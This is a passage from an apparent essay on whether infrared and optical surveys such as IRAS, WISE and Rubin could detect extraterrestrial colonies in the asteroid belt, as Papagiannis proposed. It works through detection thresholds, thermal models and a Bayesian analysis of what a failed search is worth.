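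The catalog came late and was much smaller than he had hoped. A shortage of money at NASA stopped the asteroid work in 1984, and when it resumed several months later, half of the programmers had left. NASA's *Asteroid and Comet Survey* appeared in October 1986, with 1,811 known asteroids and 25 comets. The survey used the orbits of about 3,450 asteroids to predict where each would be when IRAS scanned that part of the sky, then looked for a matching source. This method suited measuring known asteroids, but it could find a colony only if someone had already listed it as an asteroid.

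The first catalog also overstated the brightness of some faint sources, by as much as a factor of two, because random noise sometimes lifted them above the detection threshold. Tedesco and colleagues say this affected about 40 percent of the asteroids observed. The researchers knew of the problem before the release but lacked the resources to fix it, and corrected it only in the 1992 edition. Anyone looking for excess heat in the 1986 catalog would have risked false alarms among the faintest objects.

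### No published result

In his 1988/89 review, Papagiannis writes that he searched the IRAS data for unusual infrared signatures. He doesn't say how many objects he checked, what he counted as unusual, or what he found, and he cites only the 1985 plan for the search.

No published result from Papagiannis's IRAS search has been found. If one exists, it may be in his mid-1990s paper in volume 74 of the Astronomical Society of the Pacific's conference series. The SETI Institute's list of searches through archived data includes IRAS searches for possible Dyson spheres around other stars, but nothing by Papagiannis. In 2004, Gregory Matloff's *A Proposed Infrared Search for Artificial Kuiper Belt Objects* still described the infrared survey of asteroids as something Papagiannis had suggested.

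Papagiannis probably found no convincing candidate, since he would surely have announced one. But he may have searched the whole catalog, or only part of it before giving up. Without a list of the objects he examined and the threshold he used, we can't use his search to rule out colonies of any particular size or temperature.

### Whether IRAS could have seen a colony

Even a complete search would have had trouble with colonies of the size he proposed. IRAS orbited above the line between day and night on the Earth, and looked roughly at right angles to the Sun. In that direction an object 2.7 AU from the Sun is about 2.5 AU from the Earth. At this distance the 5-kilometer colony at 300 K has a brightness of about 0.06 jansky at both 12 and 25 microns. (The jansky is the unit astronomers use for the power received per square meter and per unit of frequency.)

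Tedesco and colleagues give the survey's 25-micron cutoff as about 0.4 jansky, three times the typical noise. They accepted no source without a detection in that band, and the colony is too faint for one by a factor of almost seven. The next table repeats the calculation for other sizes at 2.7 AU and at right angles to the Sun. The last two columns show how hot the surface would have to be for the colony to reach 0.4 jansky, and how much power it would then radiate.

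| Diameter | Brightness at 25 microns if at 300 K | Temperature needed to reach 0.4 jansky | Power radiated at that temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.002 jansky | 16,500 K | 13 million gigawatts |
| 5 km | 0.06 jansky | 910 K | 3,000 gigawatts |
| 10 km | 0.24 jansky | 380 K | 370 gigawatts |
| 13 km | 0.41 jansky | about 300 K | 240 gigawatts |

A 1-kilometer colony would need a surface almost three times as hot as the Sun's for IRAS to detect it. Only the largest of Papagiannis's colonies come near the detection limit. IRAS could point up to 30 degrees to either side of a right angle to the Sun, and at the most favorable angle, a 10-kilometer colony at 300 K on the inner edge of the belt would have reached almost 0.6 jansky. IRAS passed over a typical belt asteroid about six times, and combining those scans would have lowered the limit to about 0.17 jansky. That is low enough to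 detect the 10-kilometer colony in the table, but still almost three times too high for the 5-kilometer one.

A hotter colony would not necessarily be easier to find, and Papagiannis was right to worry that the filters might remove what he was looking for. To avoid confusing asteroids with stars, Tedesco and colleagues rejected any source brighter at 12 microns than at 25. By the calculation used above, this excludes any simple heat source above about 303 K, including the colonies in the table that reach the limit by running at 380 K or more. Another chapter of the same work gives a looser cutoff that would admit objects up to almost 800 K, so it is unclear which temperatures were actually excluded.

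An unknown colony at 300 K would have escaped notice for a different reason. The first stage of the software set aside every source whose colors resembled those of a natural body between 0.87 and 40 AU from the Sun. A dark rock at 0.87 AU has an equilibrium temperature of 298 K, so the colony would have looked like an ordinary asteroid near the Earth's orbit. No one could have told that it was too warm without knowing its true distance. A separate search for unknown objects, which found six new comets, covered only sources that moved faster than about one arcminute per hour, according to NASA. An object at 2.7 AU moves at about half that speed, too slow for that search to cover.

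Astronomers had a better chance of testing a colony if they had mistaken it for an asteroid and knew its orbit. However, the catalog reports diameters and reflectivities, which its makers calculated by assuming that all of an object's heat comes from sunlight. An object's visible brightness depends on both its size and its reflectivity, while its infrared brightness depends mainly on its size. A moderately warm colony would therefore appear in the catalog as a larger, darker asteroid. If it gave off twice the expected infrared light, its calculated surface area would be twice the true value and its calculated reflectivity half the true value.

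Tedesco and colleagues rejected ten otherwise acceptable matches because the calculated reflectivity was below 1 percent, lower than that of any well-observed asteroid. They suspected noise, background sources or poor measurements in visible light, all of which are much more likely than a colony. But anyone repeating Papagiannis's search should check these rejected matches among the first objects, along with the asteroids that the researchers flagged because different measurements gave very different reflectivities.

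The IRAS catalogs could have revealed a large, warm object with a known orbit. In the middle of the belt, an object with a surface at 300 K would have had to be at least 13 kilometers across. Papagiannis had hoped his search would at least place some upper limits on colonization, but it could have set almost no limits on colonies 1 to 10 kilometers across, even if he had checked every cataloged object and found them all normal.

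## What later surveys can and cannot exclude

Nearly fifty years after Papagiannis's first paper, the limits on colonies in the solar system are still weak. In *Technosignatures in the Solar System*, Lazio (2026) tried to refute the hypothesis that at least one extraterrestrial object is in the solar system today, but could not do so with existing sky surveys and spacecraft images. In his view, the data allow "only extremely crude upper limits," and some fairly large objects would have escaped notice.

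### Detection without recognition

Much of the difficulty is in telling artificial objects from natural ones after a telescope has found them. Lazio imagines a perfectly reflective object of one square kilometer at 5 AU, about as far from the Sun as Jupiter, and calculates its brightness as magnitude 19.5 (higher magnitudes are fainter). The usual formula for asteroids gives about 22, but either would be easy to detect for the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which reaches beyond magnitude 24 in a single exposure. Lazio's object would appear as another point of light among the more than a million asteroids that astronomers expect Rubin to find in the belt and the over 100,000 they expect it to find near Jupiter's orbit.

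A colony a kilometer across and as dark as a carbon-rich asteroid would look as bright as an asteroid of that size, reaching about magnitude 22 when closest to the Earth. The Rubin Observatory should therefore record most of the colonies Papagiannis proposed, if they are 1 to 10 kilometers across, and list them as asteroids. Telescopes on the ground could not identify them by shape, because an object 10 kilometers across spans only about 0.015 arcseconds at 1 AU. Radar can show details a few meters across on an asteroid as close as the Moon, but the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so an echo from the middle of the belt would be almost 200 billion times weaker.

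Astronomers have mistaken artificial objects for asteroids before. They first listed 2020 SO as a near-Earth asteroid, but its unusually slow motion relative to the Earth led to the suggestion that it was the Centaur rocket stage that had launched the Surveyor 2 Moon probe in 1966. A team led by Vishnu Reddy then took near-infrared spectra and found several features that matched a Centaur. Lazio points out that without the odd orbit, astronomers might have had no reason to take a spectrum. A colony in the belt would probably have neither an odd orbit nor a recognizable spectrum, since Papagiannis expected colonies to follow ordinary asteroid orbits, and nobody knows what the spectrum of an extraterrestrial habitat would look like.

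A colony might still be detected if it used its engines. In 2001, radar observers tracking a supposed asteroid, 2001 DO47, found that its path had abruptly changed. The object was NASA's Wind spacecraft, which had fired its engines between observations. Gentle, continuous thrust is harder to recognize. Astronomers have recently identified "dark comets," which depart from the paths they would follow under gravity alone but show no visible gas or dust. Spacecraft engines could produce the same accelerations, though Lazio thinks these objects are probably natural.

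Surveys can measure the colors of far more objects than anyone can study with a spectrograph. Davenport, Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects*, give the colors of the Tesla Roadster that SpaceX sent into orbit around the Sun in 2018. These colors are unusual, but several known asteroids share them. Suppose that one natural asteroid in a thousand has colors as odd as a colony's. A million asteroids would then include a thousand false candidates, so even if the belt held one colony, any given candidate would have only about a one in a thousand chance of being it. Requiring a second oddity, equally rare and unrelated to the first, would cut the false candidates to about one. Vidal and colleagues suggest looking at how objects polarize sunlight, because a metal surface should polarize it differently from rock.

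### What WISE could measure

Heat could be another such oddity, and the data are now much better than those Papagiannis had. NASA's Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer, WISE, surveyed the whole sky in 2010 at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. *Preliminary Results from NEOWISE* (Mainzer, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) reports that WISE observed more than 154,000 belt asteroids, about 33,000 of them new. The first IRAS catalog had 1,811 asteroids. WISE also improved on IRAS in two important ways. Its software looked for sources that moved between exposures, whether or not they were already known, and none of the filters the team describes rejects a source for having a strange color.

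The most common size in the WISE sample is between 1.9 and 5.9 kilometers, depending on how reflective the asteroids are. WISE also detected smaller asteroids, but it missed a growing share of them as size decreased. Detection depends on temperature as well as size. The WISE team estimates sensitivities of 0.85 and 5.5 millijanskys at 12 and 22 microns for eight combined exposures. The search for moving objects used single exposures, which are about 2.8 times less sensitive. The table applies those limits to a colony with a uniform surface temperature, 2.7 AU from the Sun and observed at right angles to the Sun's direction.

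| Surface temperature | Smallest diameter detectable at 12 microns | Smallest diameter detectable at both 12 and 22 microns |
|---|---|---|
| 169 K (sunlight only) | 4.8 km | 5.9 km |
| 235 K | 1.8 km | 3.4 km |
| 300 K | 1.0 km | 2.4 km |

The last column matters most because measuring a temperature requires detections in two bands. WISE could have measured the temperature of a 300 K colony as small as 2.4 kilometers across, which would radiate about 8 gigawatts. IRAS could detect such a colony only if it was at least 13 kilometers across. A warm colony 5 kilometers across should appear about ten times in the WISE data.

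Whether anyone would notice it there is less certain. Masiero, Mainzer and colleagues (2011), in *Main Belt Asteroids with WISE/NEOWISE I*, calculated sizes with a thermal model in which the hottest point of an asteroid, directly under the Sun, has the temperature

T = [S(1 − A) / (ηεσd²)]^¼

Here S, A, σ and d have the same meaning as in the equilibrium formula, and ε is how efficiently the surface radiates heat, which the researchers set at 0.9. The beaming parameter, η, accounts for rotation and surface roughness. With two thermal bands, the researchers could adjust η until the model fitted the data, which they did for 66,406 asteroids. Most values are near 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but they range from 0.3 to about 3.1.

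The model has no term for heat from inside the object, so an internal power source would show up as a low value of η. At 2.7 AU, a colony with a 300 K surface would need a value of about 0.3, at the bottom of the range. A colony at a uniform 224 K would fit with η close to 1.0 and look like a typical asteroid, although it would give off about three times as much energy as it absorbed from the Sun. Such a colony, if 5 kilometers across, could generate about 7.5 gigawatts without standing out. The test is therefore much better at detecting colonies near room temperature than those that are only moderately warm.

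Masiero and colleagues published the fitted value for each asteroid, so anyone could pick out the lowest ones and check them for errors. A real colony might still be missing from that list, because about 10,000 other objects had been observed too briefly to determine an orbit, and without a distance nobody can say how warm they should be. The researchers also treat a belt asteroid with the colors of a different population as a possible case of a mistaken orbit. That is sensible, since an object that looks too warm for the belt is usually closer to the Sun, but a colony would probably be dismissed for the same reason.

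### Asteroids that seem too warm

Lazio writes that WISE found multiple objects whose spectra were inconsistent with their expected temperatures. He cites Mainzer, Grav and colleagues (2011), *Thermal Model Calibration for Minor Planets Observed with WISE/NEOWISE: Comparison with IRAS*, but that paper names no such objects. It compares WISE and IRAS sizes for 1,742 asteroids and finds that they generally agree. None of the fitted beaming parameters was below about 0.53, which at 2.7 AU corresponds to a uniform surface at about 260 K. This is some evidence against warm colonies, but most asteroids bright enough for IRAS are larger than the colonies Papagiannis proposed.

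In a companion paper with the same main title, Mainzer and colleagues do report a mismatch. They tested the model on 50 objects whose sizes were known from radar, spacecraft or timing how long the objects blocked a star's light. Objects hotter than about 300 K at the point directly facing the Sun tended not to match the predicted brightness. The researchers suggest three possible reasons: imperfect knowledge of how the detectors respond to different wavelengths, errors in the sizes or visible brightnesses, and a surface temperature pattern that differs from the model's. The warmer objects were mostly near-Earth asteroids seen partly from the side, for which the third problem is worst. Even for objects that fit the model well, its brightness errors were at least 5 to 10 percent, enough to shift an estimated temperature near 224 K by up to about 10 degrees.

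Natural objects can also fail the test. WISE measured comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko at 179 K in January 2010 and 155 K in July, each time about 20 degrees above the expected temperature. If these readings were right, the comet was giving off at least 60 percent more energy than it absorbed. Silicate dust emits strongly at 10 to 12 microns, inside one of the WISE bands, and may have made the comet look warmer than it was. The Rosetta spacecraft later spent two years beside the comet and found ice, rock and dust.

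Newer telescopes can separate some of these effects. SPHEREx, which was already observing when Lazio wrote, records spectra of the whole sky at wavelengths up to 5 microns, and NEO Surveyor will observe in two bands between 4 and 10 microns. Extra heat raises an object's brightness most at shorter wavelengths. At 2.7 AU, a colony at 300 K should be about four times as bright at 12 microns as a natural asteroid of the same size, and about twenty times as bright at 5 microns. A detailed spectrum can also show whether extra light comes from a mineral or from a warm surface.

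### A factory on an asteroid

The colonists might also live or work on a natural asteroid, and then most of the infrared light would come from rock. Lazio considers a factory 30 meters on a side at 1,000 K, on an asteroid whose surface is at 100 K. A camera whose pixels each cover a square kilometer would see both together. He multiplies the ratio of the temperatures by the ratio of the areas:

(1,000 / 100) × (900 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.009

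The factory would therefore brighten its pixel by about 1 percent, close to the precision a thermal instrument in lunar orbit has already achieved.

That estimate is much too pessimistic for an infrared camera. Brightness is proportional to temperature only at wavelengths far longer than those at which the cooler surface mainly radiates, or roughly a millimeter for rock at 100 K. Total emitted power is proportional to the fourth power of temperature, so the factory would emit 10,000 times as much power per square meter as the rock. With 0.0009 times the rock's area, it would emit nine times as much power as the rest of the pixel, about 51 megawatts compared with 6.

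Midday rock in the belt can reach 240 K, which reduces the contrast. The factory would then add only 27 percent to the pixel's total power, though at 5 microns it would still be almost nine times as bright as the rock. A spacecraft with the right camera should find it easily. It could not be detected from Earth, because its 51 megawatts is only about 0.3 percent of the heat that a 10-kilometer asteroid gives off.

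### How much of the belt spacecraft have photographed

Spacecraft have visited only about ten of the belt's asteroids. Lazio mentions proposals to send up to a hundred small probes, each to a different asteroid. But if the belt held one colony among a million objects, a hundred random visits would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it.

For Ceres, Lazio lists a best resolution of about half a kilometer, but the Dawn spacecraft, which orbited Ceres from 2015, took sharper images than that. His figure comes from an atlas of images taken during one of Dawn's higher orbits. *Resolved Spectrophotometric Properties of the Ceres Surface from Dawn Framing Camera Images* (2017) gives 410 meters per pixel for that orbit and about 35 meters per pixel for the lowest mapping orbit. According to JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, Dawn photographed 99.8 percent of Ceres at the finer scale.

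*The brittle boulders of dwarf planet Ceres* (2021), which mapped boulders in Dawn's images, reports that the survey probably missed some about three pixels, or 100 meters, across, because boulders near the equator cast short shadows. A 30-meter factory would be smaller than one pixel. The images are good evidence against large, exposed structures on Ceres, but they cannot rule out small or buried ones.

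Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, estimated that at most a thousandth of the asteroid belt had been searched well enough to find robotic probes of 1 to 10 meters. Their estimate has little bearing on colonies a thousand times larger, which astronomers can easily detect with telescopes but may not recognize as artificial.

### What a failed search is worth

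Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu used Bayes' rule to work out how much a failed search should change anyone's mind. Let p be the probability of a colony before the search, and s the chance that the search would find a colony if there were one. A search can find nothing because it missed the colony, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is no colony, which has probability 1 − p. The probability that a colony exists after a search finds nothing is therefore

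p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

The starting probabilities in this table are only illustrations.

| Probability before the search | After a failed search with s = 0.1% | With s = 10% | With s = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.999% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.99% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 49.97% | 47.4% | 9.1% |

By this calculation, a failed search is always evidence against the colony unless it had no chance of success, though the evidence may be very weak. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimate that people have examined 70 to 100 percent of the Earth well enough to notice a probe, so Hart's Fact A is good evidence against visitors on the Earth. It was almost no evidence against colonies in the asteroid belt in 1978, because nobody had searched there. This was Papagiannis's original objection to Hart, and the calculation supports it.

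It also shows why WISE has not settled the matter. For a cold, well-insulated colony, s is close to zero however sensitive the infrared telescope. WISE would almost certainly have recorded the heat of a 5-kilometer colony at 300 K, but s also depends on whether someone would have noticed the unusual measurement and followed it up. Lazio writes that researchers could search existing data for such anomalies. Until they do, the large WISE catalog justifies only a modest drop in the hypothesis's probability.

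Radio silence is even weaker evidence against colonies. The beam from a transmitter like Voyager's covers about 0.002 percent of the sky, so a single colony transmitting in a random direction would have only about a 0.002 percent chance of hitting Earth with its beam.

### Whether hidden colonists can be tested

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu, like Freitas, accept the objection that no search can find colonists with the technology to stay unseen. They call such deliberate concealment the untestable zoo hypothesis and set it aside. In their testable version, the visitors are not hiding, and people have missed them only because space is large and searches have been poor. They list colonies in the asteroid belt among the more mundane possibilities of this kind.

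Papagiannis's hypothesis has two versions. Surveys can test for colonies that merely look like asteroids, but not for colonists who keep a galactic quarantine and hide their heat. Suppose someone gives each version a probability of 0.5 percent, for a total of 1 percent, and a search with a 90 percent chance of finding unconcealed colonies finds none. The total falls to about 0.55 percent, with concealed colonists making up 91 percent of it. More searching could not lower the total much below 0.5 percent.

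Anyone who still believes in the colonists after such a search must believe that they are almost certainly hidden. This position is consistent, but the search does not make hiding any more likely than it was before. The objection is therefore fair against anyone who brings in concealment only after a search has failed, but not against the hypothesis as a whole, because visible colonies are a reasonable thing to search for.

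### Later versions of the idea

In 2004, Gregory Matloff proposed applying Papagiannis's infrared test to the Kuiper belt, and gave a different reason why colonists might be there. In *A Proposed Infrared Search for Artificial Kuiper Belt Objects*, he notes that another star passes within one or two light-years of the Sun about every 100,000 years. Since the solar system formed, some 50,000 stars have come close enough for a voyage of 250 to 500 years. If one in 10,000 had a long-lived civilization when it passed, about five civilizations have had the opportunity to make the trip. This argument doesn't require colonists to have settled the whole Galaxy, so it avoids the most disputed steps of Papagiannis's. Matloff also examined infrared excesses already observed in Centaurs, icy bodies that orbit among the giant planets, and concluded that they were almost certainly not artificial.

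Forgan and Elvis (2011), in *Extrasolar Asteroid Mining as Forensic Evidence for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, cite Papagiannis but look for mining around other stars, using the debris disc around the star Vega as their example. Collisions in such a disc should produce small fragments in predictable proportions, which mining might disturb. Any single sign of mining could be natural, but they argue that several in the same system would be harder to explain naturally. Their method is harder to use on planetary systems a billion years older than ours, where advanced civilizations might be most likely, because those systems have probably lost their debris discs.

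Our own belt is much easier to examine, since chemists can analyze pieces of it that fall to the Earth as meteorites. Vidal and colleagues make a similar point in their 2026 review and say that a search for mining should start in our own solar system. But they give the belt only a short paragraph and describe it as a good place for probes, or "lurkers," to hide. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, likewise cite Papagiannis for the idea that probes might land on asteroids, but they search for flashes of light near the Earth. Later researchers have mostly followed his suggestion to look in the solar system, but for machines rather than colonists.
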